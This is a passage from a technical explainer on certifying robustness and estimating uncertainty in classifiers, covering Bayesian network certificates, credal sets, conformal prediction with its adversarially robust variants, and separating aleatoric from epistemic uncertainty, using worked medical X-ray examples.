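The certificates of GOOD and ProoD therefore have a narrower scope than their names suggest, because each one bounds the score only around a given image. A hospital can compute the bound for any X-ray, but there is no proof that the bound will be low for the next unfamiliar kind of image. The guaranteed AUROC is an average over existing test images.

The choice of training outliers makes a large difference. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that outlier training works only when the outliers closely resemble the unfamiliar inputs that later occur, and that they usually don't. Meinke and colleagues replaced the small internet photographs with a different collection because the original had offensive labels. Every method they tested then struggled to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

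The same problem affects newer detectors without certificates. Ray reports an average AUROC of 0.948 for CIFAR-10, compared with 0.883 for an ensemble of five networks. But the last stage of training used 5,000 house-number images, and one of the three test sets consisted of other house-number images, so that set does not test the detector on an unfamiliar kind of image.

An attacker can also alter a familiar X-ray so that the detector rejects it. ProoD's certificates do not cover this attack.

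### Ignorance and ambiguity in one score

A low score may also mean that an image is ambiguous rather than unfamiliar. Under ProoD, the X-ray's score of 0.55 can arise in two ways. If q, the detector's probability that the image is familiar, is 1, then the classifier's score is 0.55. If q is 0.1 and the classifier's score is 1, the result is 1 × 0.1 + 0.9/2, which is also 0.55.

An upper bound on the combined score applies equally to both cases. A physician who saw q separately could tell the cases apart and know whether to doubt the network or the image. But q would also be high in the mining town, where the X-rays look like those from the city, so it would not reveal the network's error there.

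## Guarantees over a set of possible models

The certificates described so far hold for a fixed trained network as the input varies. Other guarantees let the model vary too, and hold for all or most of a set of networks or probability distributions that might be right.

The earlier example of two laboratories shows what this can add. For a patient with a blood value of 3, both classifiers have a certified radius of 0.5, although the first laboratory's data place the boundary for disease only between 1.5 and 3.5, while the second's place it between 2.499 and 2.501. Among the boundaries that the data allow, those below 2.7 give the answer "disease" for all values within 0.3 of 3. These make up 60% of the first laboratory's range and all of the second's, so this certificate, unlike the ordinary one, reflects how much each laboratory has learned.

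### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution before training is the prior. Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior:

posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × probability of the training labels under weights w

Weight settings that fit the data badly lose probability. To classify an image, one averages the class probabilities over all weight settings, counting each in proportion to its posterior probability. The exact posterior of a realistic network is too hard to compute, so researchers approximate it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws a finite sample of weight settings, while variational inference usually fits a bell curve to each weight.

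*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) certifies two properties over a ball of inputs. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior gives the required answer for every input in the ball. Decision robustness means that the prediction averaged over the posterior is the required answer for every input in the ball.

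Probabilistic robustness and decision robustness can differ. Suppose the posterior consists of three equally likely networks, and at every point in the ball two of them give "pneumonia" a score of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.4. If each network gives the lower score somewhere in the ball, none of them is robust, so the probabilistic robustness is zero. But the average score is 0.73 everywhere in the ball, so the decision is robust.

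To bound the averaged score of a class, Wicker and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Draw a weight setting from the posterior and build a box around it, for example by letting each weight vary by 2.5 standard deviations.
2. Propagate the ball of inputs and the box of weights through the network together. This is interval bound propagation, except that the weights are now intervals too. The product of a weight and a unit's value lies between the smallest and largest of four corner products. If the weight is between 1 and 2 and the value between −1 and 3, the product is between −2 and 6.
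3. Record the lowest score l_i and the highest score u_i that any network in box i can give the class anywhere in the ball, and the posterior probability P_i of the box.
4. Repeat this for several boxes that do not overlap, and assume the worst about the posterior probability that lies outside them.

For every input in the ball,

Σ P_i × l_i ≤ averaged score ≤ Σ P_i × u_i + (1 − Σ P_i)

Suppose one box has a posterior probability of 0.5 and scores for "pneumonia" between 0.8 and 0.95, and another has a probability of 0.4 and scores between 0.6 and 0.8. The remaining 0.1 of probability adds between 0 and 0.1 to the averaged score, which is therefore at least 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.64 and at most 0.475 + 0.32 + 0.1 = 0.895. Every network in both boxes predicts "pneumonia" throughout the ball, so the probabilistic robustness is at least 0.9.

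Unlike randomized smoothing certificates, these bounds have no error rate, but they apply to the approximate posterior rather than the exact one. If the approximation misses networks that are consistent with the data, the certificate doesn't cover them. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, each box shrinks to a single sampled weight setting, so the certificate covers only the sampled settings.

### Experiments with certified Bayesian networks

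In their largest experiment, Wicker and colleagues studied aircraft collision avoidance, where 40 small Bayesian networks choose among five advisories. They divided the possible encounters into 1.8 million regions and bounded the probability that a network drawn from the posterior gives the right advice throughout each region. They proved that this probability was above 98% in 74% of the regions and below 5% in 20%. The other 6% remained undecided. The system's ordinary accuracy was 92%, so about 18% of its decisions were right but had no certificate.

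The advisories for sharp turns did worst, with only 53% and 55% of their regions certified as safe. Wicker and colleagues suspect this is because the data contain fewer examples of these advisories. If they are right, these certificates do reflect scarce data.

Wicker and colleagues also certified low confidence on unfamiliar images, using a digit classifier and 1,000 pictures of clothing. The classifier's averaged scores for the unaltered pictures never exceeded about 0.25. They guaranteed that changes of up to 0.06 per pixel could not raise any class's score above 0.4, but at 0.10 they could guarantee nothing. Unlike GOOD and ProoD, their method does not require outliers for training.

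The method came close to its limits on colour photographs of two kinds of traffic sign. With ordinary training, the network classified 98% of the test images correctly, but Wicker and colleagues could not certify any of the images they tried. Robust training made certificates possible but reduced accuracy to 72%. They certified that the network was right on 53.8% of 250 test images for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel.

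They also proved that neither class's score could exceed 0.55 for 398 of 400 images of random noise, eight of ten nonsense signs and nine of ten foreign signs. These low scores are less informative than they seem, because the network misclassifies 28% of ordinary signs. Larger networks would be harder to certify, because computing time and the looseness of the bounds both grow with the square of the number of neurons.

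### Bounds on the two kinds of uncertainty

An upper limit on the averaged scores also sets a lower limit on the total uncertainty. If neither of two classes can have an averaged score above 0.55, the entropy of the averaged prediction is at least 0.99 bits. This does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, because the networks might all give 0.5, as for X-ray A in the earlier example, or give conflicting scores, as for X-ray B.

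The same boxes of weights can also bound each kind of uncertainty. In the example with two boxes, the averaged score lies between 0.64 and 0.895, so the total uncertainty is between 0.48 and 0.94 bits. Taking the worst and best case for each box, and allowing anything from 0 to 1 bit for the remaining 10% of the posterior, puts the aleatoric estimate between 0.43 and 0.85 bits. The epistemic estimate is the total minus the aleatoric estimate, so it could be anything from 0 to 0.51 bits. These bounds are valid but too wide to be much use to a physician. Smaller boxes would tighten them, but it would take many more boxes to cover the posterior.

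Tight bounds would not help in the mining town either, because the posterior there still comes from the city's patients.

### How wrong the learned distribution could be

Detavernier and De Bock do not have to decide which models are plausible. Their approach, robustness quantification, measures how wrong the learned distribution could be before the prediction changes. It requires a generative classifier, which learns the joint probability of each class c and each combination of features f.

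Suppose that an arbitrary distribution replaces a share e of the learned one. Let a be the joint probability of the predicted class and the observed features, let b be the joint probability of the runner-up and the same features, and let D = a − b. The threshold follows in four steps:

1. The part of the learned distribution that remains contributes (1 − e) × a to the predicted class and (1 − e) × b to the runner-up.
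2. In the worst case, the replacement consists entirely of cases with the observed features and the runner-up class, which adds e to the runner-up.
3. The two classes tie when (1 − e) × b + e = (1 − e) × a, or e = (1 − e) × D.
4. Solving for e gives

e = D / (1 + D)

Since D is at most 1, the threshold is at most one half.

Suppose a classifier with two classes gives joint probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 for one patient, and 0.0003 and 0.0001 for another. The confidence score is 0.75 for both, because 0.03/0.04 = 0.0003/0.0004. But the threshold is 0.02/1.02, or about 0.02, for the first patient and only about 0.0002 for the second.

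In a hospital with 10,000 records, 300 ill and 100 healthy people have the first patient's findings, and it would take about 196 replaced records to produce a tie. Only three ill people and one healthy person have the second patient's findings, so two replaced records are enough. Unlike the confidence score, the threshold depends on how common the findings are.

This can also be a weakness, because long lists of findings are always rare. Suppose half the patients are ill, and each finding occurs in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, independently of the other findings. For a patient with one such finding, D is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 and the threshold is 0.23. For a patient with ten such findings, illness is almost certain, but D is only about 0.054 and the threshold falls to 0.05.

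Detavernier and De Bock also propose a second threshold, which they call local to distinguish it from the first, global one. It is tailored to naive Bayes classifiers, which treat features as independent within each class and so multiply the probability of the class by the probability of each feature given the class. The local threshold allows an error of the same share e in each of these probabilities separately, instead of one error in the joint distribution. In the example, the local threshold is again 0.23 for one finding but rises to 0.35 for ten.

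### Comparison with uncertainty measures

Detavernier and De Bock compared both thresholds with five measures of uncertainty on artificial data. They trained naive Bayes classifiers on 25, 50 or 100 examples, some of them from a distribution that differed from the test distribution. For each measure, they sorted 1,000 test cases from most to least reliable and calculated accuracy on the highest-ranked cases. The uncertainty measures performed worse as the training sets shrank and the two distributions moved apart, while the thresholds' performance declined less. With 100 examples and no difference between the distributions, the thresholds were competitive with the uncertainty measures.

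Results on real data were mixed. In *Robustness and uncertainty*, Detavernier and De Bock rejected the least reliable cases first and averaged the accuracy on the remaining cases over all rejection rates. They also combined the two rankings, with a weight chosen on the training data. The table shows results for four of their 14 data sets.

| Data set | Entropy | Global threshold | Local threshold | Entropy and global threshold combined |
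|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.9968 | 0.9961 | 0.9962 | 0.9978 |
| Solar Flare (big) | 0.8603 | 0.8693 | 0.8926 | 0.8836 |
| German Credit | 0.8338 | 0.7972 | 0.8380 | 0.8376 |
| SPECT Heart | 0.9458 | 0.5738 | 0.8915 | 0.9457 |

Entropy beat the global threshold on 11 of the 14 data sets and the local threshold on eight. The global threshold failed badly on SPECT Heart, perhaps because it penalises rare combinations of features even when the diagnosis is clear. The combined ranking was usually the best or close to it. The gain on Breast Cancer looks tiny because it is an average over all rejection rates. When the classifier rejected 10% of the cases, the combined ranking more than halved the error rate on the remaining cases compared with entropy alone.

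These thresholds measure how much error a prediction can tolerate, not how much error there is. Suppose 10% of patients at the city hospital have the shadow on their X-rays. Since 95% of those have pneumonia, the joint probabilities are 0.095 and 0.005, and the threshold is 0.09/1.09, or about 8%. If the shadow is equally common in the mining town, the joint probability of pneumonia and shadow there is only 0.01. Replacing a share e of the city's distribution leaves at least (1 − e) × 0.095, so e must be at least 89% to reach 0.01. The actual error is therefore more than ten times the tolerance, but the calculation cannot reveal this because it uses only the city's distribution.

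### Credal sets

A credal set is a set of probability distributions all treated as possible. It can be used to show that a prediction holds for every distribution in the set, but someone has to choose which distributions to include. In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) choose them by relative likelihood. They find the model under which the training labels are most probable, then keep every model under which those labels are at least α times as probable as under the first.

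Suppose 14 of 20 patients with the same X-ray have pneumonia. The best estimate of the share p is 0.7, and the relative likelihood of any other value is

(p/0.7)¹⁴ × ((1 − p)/0.3)⁶

With α = 0.15, the credal set contains all values from about 0.48 to 0.87. If 280 of 400 patients have pneumonia, it contains only those from 0.65 to 0.74. "Pneumonia" is then the more probable diagnosis under every distribution in the set, whereas with 20 patients it is the less probable one under some of them.

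A common measure of the epistemic uncertainty in a credal set is the gap between its upper and lower entropy, which are the highest and lowest entropies of any distribution in the set. With 20 patients, the highest is 1 bit (at p = 0.5) and the lowest is 0.57 bits, so the gap is 0.43 bits. With 400 patients, the gap falls to 0.11 bits. For a learner who considers every value of p from 0 to 1 possible, the gap is 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. Wimmer and colleagues objected to mutual information because it is only 0.28 bits for a learner who treats all those values as equally likely.

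The entropy gap depends on where the set lies as well as on its width. Entropy is nearly flat around one half, so a set from 0.4 to 0.6 has a gap of only 0.03 bits, while an equally wide set from 0 to 0.2 has a gap of 0.72 bits.

Building a credal set for a neural network usually requires training many networks, but Hofman and colleagues need only one. For each class, they add the same constant t to that class's logit on every training example and find how far t can move in each direction before the relative likelihood drops below α. Applying the two extreme values of t to a new image gives the lowest and highest probability of the class. The method takes little enough compute to use on large pretrained models, for which training an ensemble is impractical.

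But the limits on t are the same for every image. If the network gives class k the probability p_k, the shifted probability is

p_k × eᵗ / (1 − p_k + p_k × eᵗ)

which depends on the image only through p_k. Two X-rays with the same class probabilities therefore get the same credal set, even if one resembles thousands of training images and the other resembles none. This may help to explain why the ensemble methods in their comparison were slightly better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

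Hofman and colleagues also test whether the sets contain the true distribution, p*(y|x), which they estimate from images and sentences that many people have labelled. They define coverage as the probability that the set for a random input contains p*(y|x). Wider sets have higher coverage but are less informative, and the set of all distributions always contains the true one. On CIFAR-10, their method offered a better trade-off between coverage and informativeness than most of the methods they compared it with. However, α controls only the fit to the training data, and choosing it does not guarantee any particular coverage.

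### Whether the true distribution is in the set

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that ensembles and Bayesian networks leave out bias and part of the effect of limited data.

Bias arises because training on limited data requires regularization, which favours simple functions. All the members of an ensemble can then have the same error, so their predictions agree even though they are wrong. Jiménez and colleagues tested this on a curve that oscillates rapidly in a region with hardly any noise. The ensemble smoothed out the oscillations, its estimate of epistemic uncertainty there was low, and its errors were counted as noise. For example, if the noise has a variance of 0.01 and every network is off by 0.5, a network that learns the noise level from its errors will estimate a variance of 0.01 + 0.5² = 0.26.

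The members of a standard ensemble also train on the same data. They differ only in random choices such as their starting weights, so their disagreement does not show how the predictions would have changed with a different sample of patients. To measure both effects, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 data sets and trained ten networks on each. A standard ensemble of ten underestimated the resulting variation, as did the other methods they tested, including ensembles that resample the training data. The researchers recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds.

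Young's results show that even this can be unsafe. Take a linear model with more weights than training examples. Training adjusts only the combinations of weights that the examples constrain and leaves the rest at their random starting values. The variance of the ensemble's predictions at an input x is therefore

α² × s(x)

where α is now the scale of the starting weights and s(x) is the squared length of the part of x that is at right angles to every training input. For a Bayesian whose prior has scale τ, the correct variance is τ² × s(x). If α is twice τ, the ensemble overstates the variance by a factor of four, and if α is half of τ, it understates it by the same factor. Yet α is a setting of the training procedure, and nothing in the data ties it to τ.

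The members of an ensemble can also agree completely while epistemic uncertainty remains. In the earlier example, a child has the same X-ray as the adults in the training data, and either 90% or 10% of such children have the disease. Young considers networks trained on many simulated problems in which these two cases are equally common. A prediction of 50% gives the lowest log loss, so every network learns to predict 50%. A faithful sample from the posterior would instead contain equal numbers of networks that predict 90% and networks that predict 10%.

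In Young's experiment with ensembles of eight, the epistemic estimate fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, while the true value stayed at 0.53 bits. A calibration test would not reveal this error, because 50% is the correct average over the simulated problems. The situation of a hospital that trains an ensemble once on a single data set is closer to the linear example, where the starting weights determine how much the ensemble's members disagree.

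The estimates may also fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues cite work by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates were highly correlated. If the X-rays rank in almost the same order on both estimates, a physician gains little from seeing the second. But the correlation does not prove that either estimate is wrong, since ambiguous images may also be the hardest to learn from.

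### Ranking inputs by uncertainty

An estimate with the wrong scale can still be useful for ranking. If the hospital's physicians have time to review 100 X-rays a day, they need to know which 100 to choose, and an estimate that is wrong by the same factor everywhere puts the X-rays in the right order. The variance of Young's linear ensemble is wrong by the factor (α/τ)² at every input, so it ranks the inputs correctly. The ensemble whose members all answer 50% is unreliable even for ranking, because its members barely disagree about the child.

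Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared many methods on ImageNet, using a common type of network and averaging over three runs. One task was to use total uncertainty to reject the images most likely to be misclassified. A single ordinary network was highly competitive, although some ensembles and credal methods did better.

The other task was to detect out-of-distribution inputs by their epistemic uncertainty. On images very different from ImageNet, standard ensembles and credal sets based on relative likelihood clearly beat the single network. Evidential methods, which train one network to output a distribution over label distributions, did worse than the single network at rejecting errors and were among the worst at detecting unfamiliar images. For rejecting errors, how researchers built the ensemble seemed to matter more than whether they represented its predictions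 as a credal set or a distribution.

The benchmark supports using ensembles to decide which images to review, but it does not show that the epistemic estimates are accurate. Jiménez and colleagues object that a method can do well on such tasks for reasons unrelated to epistemic uncertainty, and that rejecting errors depends on total uncertainty, not on how it is divided into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

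A ranking also does not determine where the hospital should set its cutoff. The 100 most uncertain X-rays may include nearly all of the day's errors or only a few, and as with the certified radius, the hospital can find out which only from its own diagnoses.

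## Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction uses the hospital's own diagnoses to produce a set of labels for each new patient. On average, the sets contain the true label at a chosen rate. The method works with any classifier, even a badly trained one, and needs no estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

### The procedure

Suppose a hospital accepts that 10% of its sets will miss the correct diagnosis. It collects 999 diagnosed patients whose X-rays the network did not see in training. The standard version, which Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) describe in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, then has three steps:

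1. For each of the 999 patients, compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means a bad prediction.
2. Sort the scores and take number (999 + 1) × 0.9 = 900, counting from the smallest, as the threshold.
3. For a new patient, compute the score of every possible diagnosis and output all those whose score does not exceed the threshold.

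If the 900th score is 0.6, each set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.4. The X-ray with 0.55 for "pneumonia" and 0.45 for "no pneumonia" gets both labels, while an X-ray with 0.8 and 0.2 gets only "pneumonia". With a very accurate network, the 900th score might be 0.3. A label would then need a probability of at least 0.7, so the first X-ray's set would be empty.

The method assumes only that the calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which the 1,000 could have arrived is equally likely. Random draws from one population satisfy this. The score of the new patient's correct diagnosis is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The set contains that diagnosis if the rank is at most 900, which has a probability of 90% if there are no ties. For n calibration cases and an error rate α, Javanmardi, Waegeman and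 colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, give the general guarantee as

1 − α ≤ P(true label in set) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

where the upper limit again requires that there are no ties.

This probability averages over the choice of calibration patients as well as new patients. A hospital that calibrates only once may get coverage above or below that average. Under mild assumptions, its actual coverage follows a known bell-shaped distribution, as Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) note in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*. With 999 calibration patients, coverage will usually lie between 88% and 92%, and with 99, between about 84% and 95%.

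### Coverage and the two kinds of uncertainty

The coverage guarantee depends on real diagnoses, which a robustness certificate does not use. The program that answers "pneumonia" for every image has an infinite certified radius. If it gives "pneumonia" a probability of 1, every healthy patient has a score of 1. If clearly more than 10% of the calibration patients are healthy, the threshold is 1 and every set contains both labels. These sets have the promised coverage but are obviously useless, because they never rule out either label.

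A prediction set that omits the recorded diagnosis counts against coverage whether the image was ambiguous or the network had learned too little, so the guarantee covers aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together. If annotators mislabel some patients, the sets still contain the recorded diagnosis at the promised rate, but not necessarily the true one.

The size of a prediction set does not show which kind of uncertainty made it large. X-rays A and B from the earlier example both have an averaged score of 0.5, so both get a two-label set, even though the two models agree about A and disagree about B.

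A prediction set can also be small when epistemic uncertainty is high. In the mining town, the network still gives "pneumonia" a score of 0.95 for patients with the shadow. With the city's threshold of 0.6, each of them gets a set containing only "pneumonia", which is wrong for 90% of them. The coverage guarantee does not apply here because these patients are not exchangeable with the city's calibration patients.

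### Average coverage and coverage for each input

Calibrating in the mining town restores the guarantee, but it may not help the patients with the shadow. Suppose 5% of all patients there have the shadow, and 4.5% have the shadow but not pneumonia. The patients in this second group have a score of 0.95. If few other patients have scores that high, the 900th of 999 scores is below 0.95, and the sets still leave out "no pneumonia" for everyone with the shadow.

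| Patients in the mining town | Share of all patients | Sets that contain the correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| With the shadow | 5% | 10% |
| Without the shadow | 95% | 94.2% |
| All | 100% | 90% |

The hospital could calibrate separately on patients with the shadow. Their threshold would be 0.95, so each of them would get both labels. But the hospital must know about the group beforehand and have enough diagnosed patients in it. For a 10% error rate it needs at least nine, because with eight patients the threshold would have to be the ninth-ranked score, and there are only eight scores.

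Ideally, coverage would be at least 90% among the patients who share any given input x. Vovk (2012) and later Barber and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this in a useful way without further assumptions. When images vary continuously, the calibration data almost certainly contain no patient with exactly the new image. A second population could differ from the real one only in a tiny region around this image, where every patient has some other diagnosis. A sample of 999 patients would almost certainly look the same in both populations. A method that works in both must therefore include that other diagnosis at least 90% of the time for this image, and the same argument applies to every diagnosis. Its prediction sets would then be no smaller on average than if it ignored the image and included each label with a probability of 0.9.

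Barber and colleagues also considered the weaker aim of 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least, say, 5% of patients. Lowering the overall error rate to 0.5% is enough, because even if every miss fell in one such group, at most 10% of that group would be missed. They proved that no method can do much better without further assumptions, and sets with an error rate of 0.5% are usually very large.

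A different score, called the adaptive score, can spread coverage more evenly in practice. For each label, it adds the probabilities of all higher-ranked labels and a random fraction of the label's own probability. If the network gives three labels 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the second label's score lies between 0.6 and 0.9. Javanmardi and colleagues note that if the network's probabilities equal p*(y|x), this score produces the smallest sets with the required coverage at every input. We cannot rely on this result when there is epistemic uncertainty, because the network's probabilities may then differ from p*(y|x).

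### Coverage under perturbations

An attacker who alters the new X-ray breaks exchangeability, because the calibration images are unaltered. Gendler and colleagues found that an attack on CIFAR-10 images reduced the coverage of ordinary conformal sets from 90% to about 30%. They were the first to combine conformal prediction with randomized smoothing to prevent this loss of coverage.

Their method averages each label's score over many noisy copies of the image and applies Φ⁻¹ to the average. A perturbation of norm r can raise this value by at most r/σ, so they raise the threshold by the same amount. If the correct label's value was below the old threshold for the clean image, it is below the new one for every version perturbed by at most r. The sets therefore keep their 90% coverage.

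Suppose σ is 0.25, r is 0.125 and the threshold for the average score is 0.6. Since Φ⁻¹(0.6) is 0.25, the threshold rises to Φ(0.25 + 0.5) = 0.77. A label now needs an average probability of 0.23 instead of 0.40, so an X-ray with 0.7 for "pneumonia" and 0.3 for "no pneumonia" gets both labels instead of just "pneumonia".

A hospital can also keep the old threshold and calculate how far an attack could lower coverage. If 75% of the calibration scores lie at least r/σ below the threshold, coverage under attack cannot fall below 75%.

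Unlike a robustness certificate, this guarantee allows the output to change, but the set must still contain the original image's label in 90% of cases on average. The clean images must still be exchangeable, so the method protects against perturbations but not against a move to the mining town.

The proof requires exact averages, but Gendler and colleagues estimated them from a limited number of noisy copies without allowing for the error. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) corrected this. According to *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), the correction often led to sets that contained every label. To make the sets smaller, the first paper transformed the scores, and the second replaced smoothing with bounds computed from the network's weights.

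Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, found a simpler solution. They replace the average with a yes-or-no question for each noisy copy, namely whether the label's probability reaches a level τ:

1. Choose a share p of the copies, such as 0.6.
2. Find the highest τ at which 900 of the 999 calibration patients pass. A patient passes if the correct diagnosis has a probability of at least τ on at least 60% of the copies.
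3. Calculate how far a perturbation of norm r can reduce a share of 60%. By the usual smoothing formula, the result is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) − r/σ). For σ = 0.25 and r = 0.25, it is 23%.
4. For a new and possibly perturbed image, output every label that reaches τ on at least 23% of the copies.

The calculation in step 3 depends only on p, r and σ, so the hospital needs to do it only once. Earlier methods needed a separate bound for each calibration or test image. Counting yes-or-no answers also gives tighter confidence intervals than averaging scores, so the hospital needs fewer copies. On CIFAR-10, about 150 copies per image are enough for small prediction sets, while the best earlier method, CAS, needed about 2,000.

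Even when both methods use 2,000 copies, the new one gives smaller sets. The table shows the average number of labels per set on CIFAR-10 at 90% coverage and σ = 0.25.

| Radius r | CAS | Single certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2.18 | 1.95 |
| 0.25 | 2.79 | 2.39 |
| 0.50 | 7.82 | 3.48 |

The sets are larger than necessary when there is no attack. At radius 0.5, the single-certificate sets contained the recorded label in 98.9% of cases instead of the required 90%. The choice of noise level involves the same trade-off as in ordinary smoothing. With the adaptive score, the sets at radius 0.75 contained all ten labels for σ = 0.25 but an average of only 4.6 for σ = 0.5. At radius 0.06, however, the stronger noise increased the average from 1.9 labels to 2.5.

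Zargarbashi and colleagues then reduced the number of noisy copies to one per image. They add noise to each calibration image and to the new image, then run ordinary conformal prediction with a higher coverage target. If the target is c, coverage under perturbations of norm r is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − r/σ). To guarantee 90% with σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the hospital needs a target of 96.3%, so it uses the 963rd smallest of its 999 scores instead of the 900th.

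The proof must account for differences in coverage between patients. Suppose half have 100% coverage and half have 80% before the attack. The formula reduces these to 100% and 63%, which average 82%. Applied to the overall coverage of 90%, it gives 78%. Because the formula's curve bends upwards, using the overall figure never overstates the average coverage guaranteed after the attack.

The resulting sets are about as large as those of the single-certificate method with 70 to 110 copies. With a large network, 5,000 ImageNet pictures took under three minutes, compared with nearly six hours for 128 copies. But the set for a given image depends on one random draw of noise and varies more from run to run. The guarantee also averages over that draw, so an attacker who knew the noise in advance could break it.

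### Prediction sets from credal sets

None of these methods gives larger sets specifically where the network has learned too little. Javanmardi and colleagues try to do this by starting from a credal set of label distributions. If the probability of diagnosis 1 is between 0.6 and 0.7, that of diagnosis 2 between 0.3 and 0.4, and that of diagnosis 3 at most 0.1, then a prediction set containing the first two diagnoses has at least 90% coverage whichever of these distributions is right.

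In general, they give each label k a probability b_k of entering the set, and minimise the expected size Σ b_k subject to

Σ b_k × p(k) ≥ 0.9 for every distribution p in the credal set.

For X-ray B, the credal set runs from a 10% to a 90% probability of pneumonia. The solution is to include each label with probability 0.9, for an expected size of 1.8. A method that used only the averaged score of 0.5 might always include "pneumonia" and include "no pneumonia" with probability 0.8. Its expected size would also be 1.8, but its coverage would be only 82% if the true share with pneumonia were 0.1. For X-ray A, where both models give 0.5, both approaches have 90% coverage. The expected size is the same for both X-rays, although the uncertainty is purely aleatoric in A and partly epistemic in B, so even these sets do not separate the two kinds.

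Javanmardi and colleagues prove three guarantees, each with weaker assumptions about the credal sets:

- If every credal set contains p*(y|x), coverage is at least 90% at every input, and no smaller sets can guarantee this for all the distributions in the credal set. Shrinking a credal set never makes the prediction set larger.
- If the credal sets contain p*(y|x) for a share 1 − ε of inputs, coverage is at least 90% for at least that share.
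- If nothing is known about the credal sets, the hospital can replace the 0.9 in the constraint with a value chosen on calibration images whose label distributions are known. Coverage then reaches 90% at a new input with a chosen probability, such as 0.9.

These results are consistent with the impossibility proofs because the first assumes something the proofs leave open, and the other two allow exceptions. Those exceptions could all fall in one group, such as the patients with the shadow.

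The test of the third guarantee used ensembles and three data sets in which many people had labelled each input. ChaosNLI contains pairs of sentences with three possible logical relations, and QualityMRI contains scans that radiologists rated as good or bad. The table compares calibration on these label distributions with calibration on one label per input.

| Data set | Calibration on | Inputs with at least 90% coverage | Average coverage | Labels per set |
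|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | Single labels | 52% | 90% | 1.09 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | Label distributions | 90% | 98% | 1.45 |
| ChaosNLI (3 labels) | Single labels | 90% | 95% | 2.35 |
| ChaosNLI (3 labels) | Label distributions | 91% | 95% | 2.40 |
| QualityMRI (2 labels) | Single labels | 77% | 96% | 1.81 |
| QualityMRI (2 labels) | Label distributions | 94% | 99% | 1.93 |

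In the first row, average coverage is exactly 90%, but nearly half of the images have coverage below 90%. Some of these shortfalls may be tiny. When the ensemble is certain of a label, the method includes that label with a probability of about 0.9, so if 1% of people chose another label, coverage is 89.1% and the image counts as a failure.

The guarantee is of little use on the scans because the sets nearly always contain both labels. In the test of the second guarantee, the sets for the scans averaged 1.80 labels and had 90% coverage at every setting, the same as if each label were included with probability 0.9 without looking at the scan. The method did much better on CIFAR-10. When the credal sets contained the true distribution for 80% of images, 93% of images reached the required coverage, and the prediction sets averaged 1.72 labels. Raising the 80% to 90% increased the average to 6.55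 labels.

Other researchers build epistemic uncertainty into the score instead. According to Javanmardi and colleagues, Cabezas and colleagues (2025) fit a Bayesian model to the conformal scores, and Azizi and colleagues (2026) balance estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty when predicting a number, but neither method has comparable guarantees for individual inputs. *CREDO* (2026) also predicts numbers, but represents epistemic uncertainty with a credal set and then adjusts the resulting intervals by conformal prediction. This adjustment secures the usual average coverage even if the credal set is wrong. Whether the intervals widen for the right patients still depends on how well the credal set reflects what the model has not learned.

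## Separating the two kinds with repeated labels

To separate ambiguity from a lack of learning, which prediction sets cannot do, a hospital needs more than one label for the same image.

### One label and two labels

In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) imagine a network that predicts from an X-ray whether a patient needs a cast. It gives a large group of scans the same score of 50%. The uncertainty is purely aleatoric if every scan in the group is ambiguous and physicians would split evenly over each one. It is purely epistemic if half of the scans clearly call for a cast and half clearly do not, but the network cannot distinguish them.

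Suppose one physician labels each scan and no scan appears twice. In either group, about half of the labels will be "cast", in no particular order, so even a million scans would not be enough to tell the two kinds of group apart. A second, independent opinion on each scan makes it possible to distinguish them. With 1 for "cast" and 0 for "no cast", the pairs of labels occur at these rates.

| Pair of labels | Ambiguous group | Mixed group |
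|---|---|---|
| 00 | 25% | 50% |
| 01 | 25% | 0% |
| 10 | 25% | 0% |
| 11 | 25% | 50% |

Most real groups lie somewhere in between. If a share p of physicians would choose a cast for a scan, two of them disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single label. Suppose half of all labels in a group are "cast" and 30% of the pairs disagree.

- The total variance of a label is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
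- The aleatoric part is half the rate of disagreement, or 0.15.
- The epistemic part is the remaining 0.10, which is the variance of p between the scans in the group.

### Loss functions for single labels

Evidential methods try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty with only one label per input. They output a distribution over label distributions, and its spread is meant to express the epistemic uncertainty. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) showed in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that the usual loss functions reward false certainty instead.

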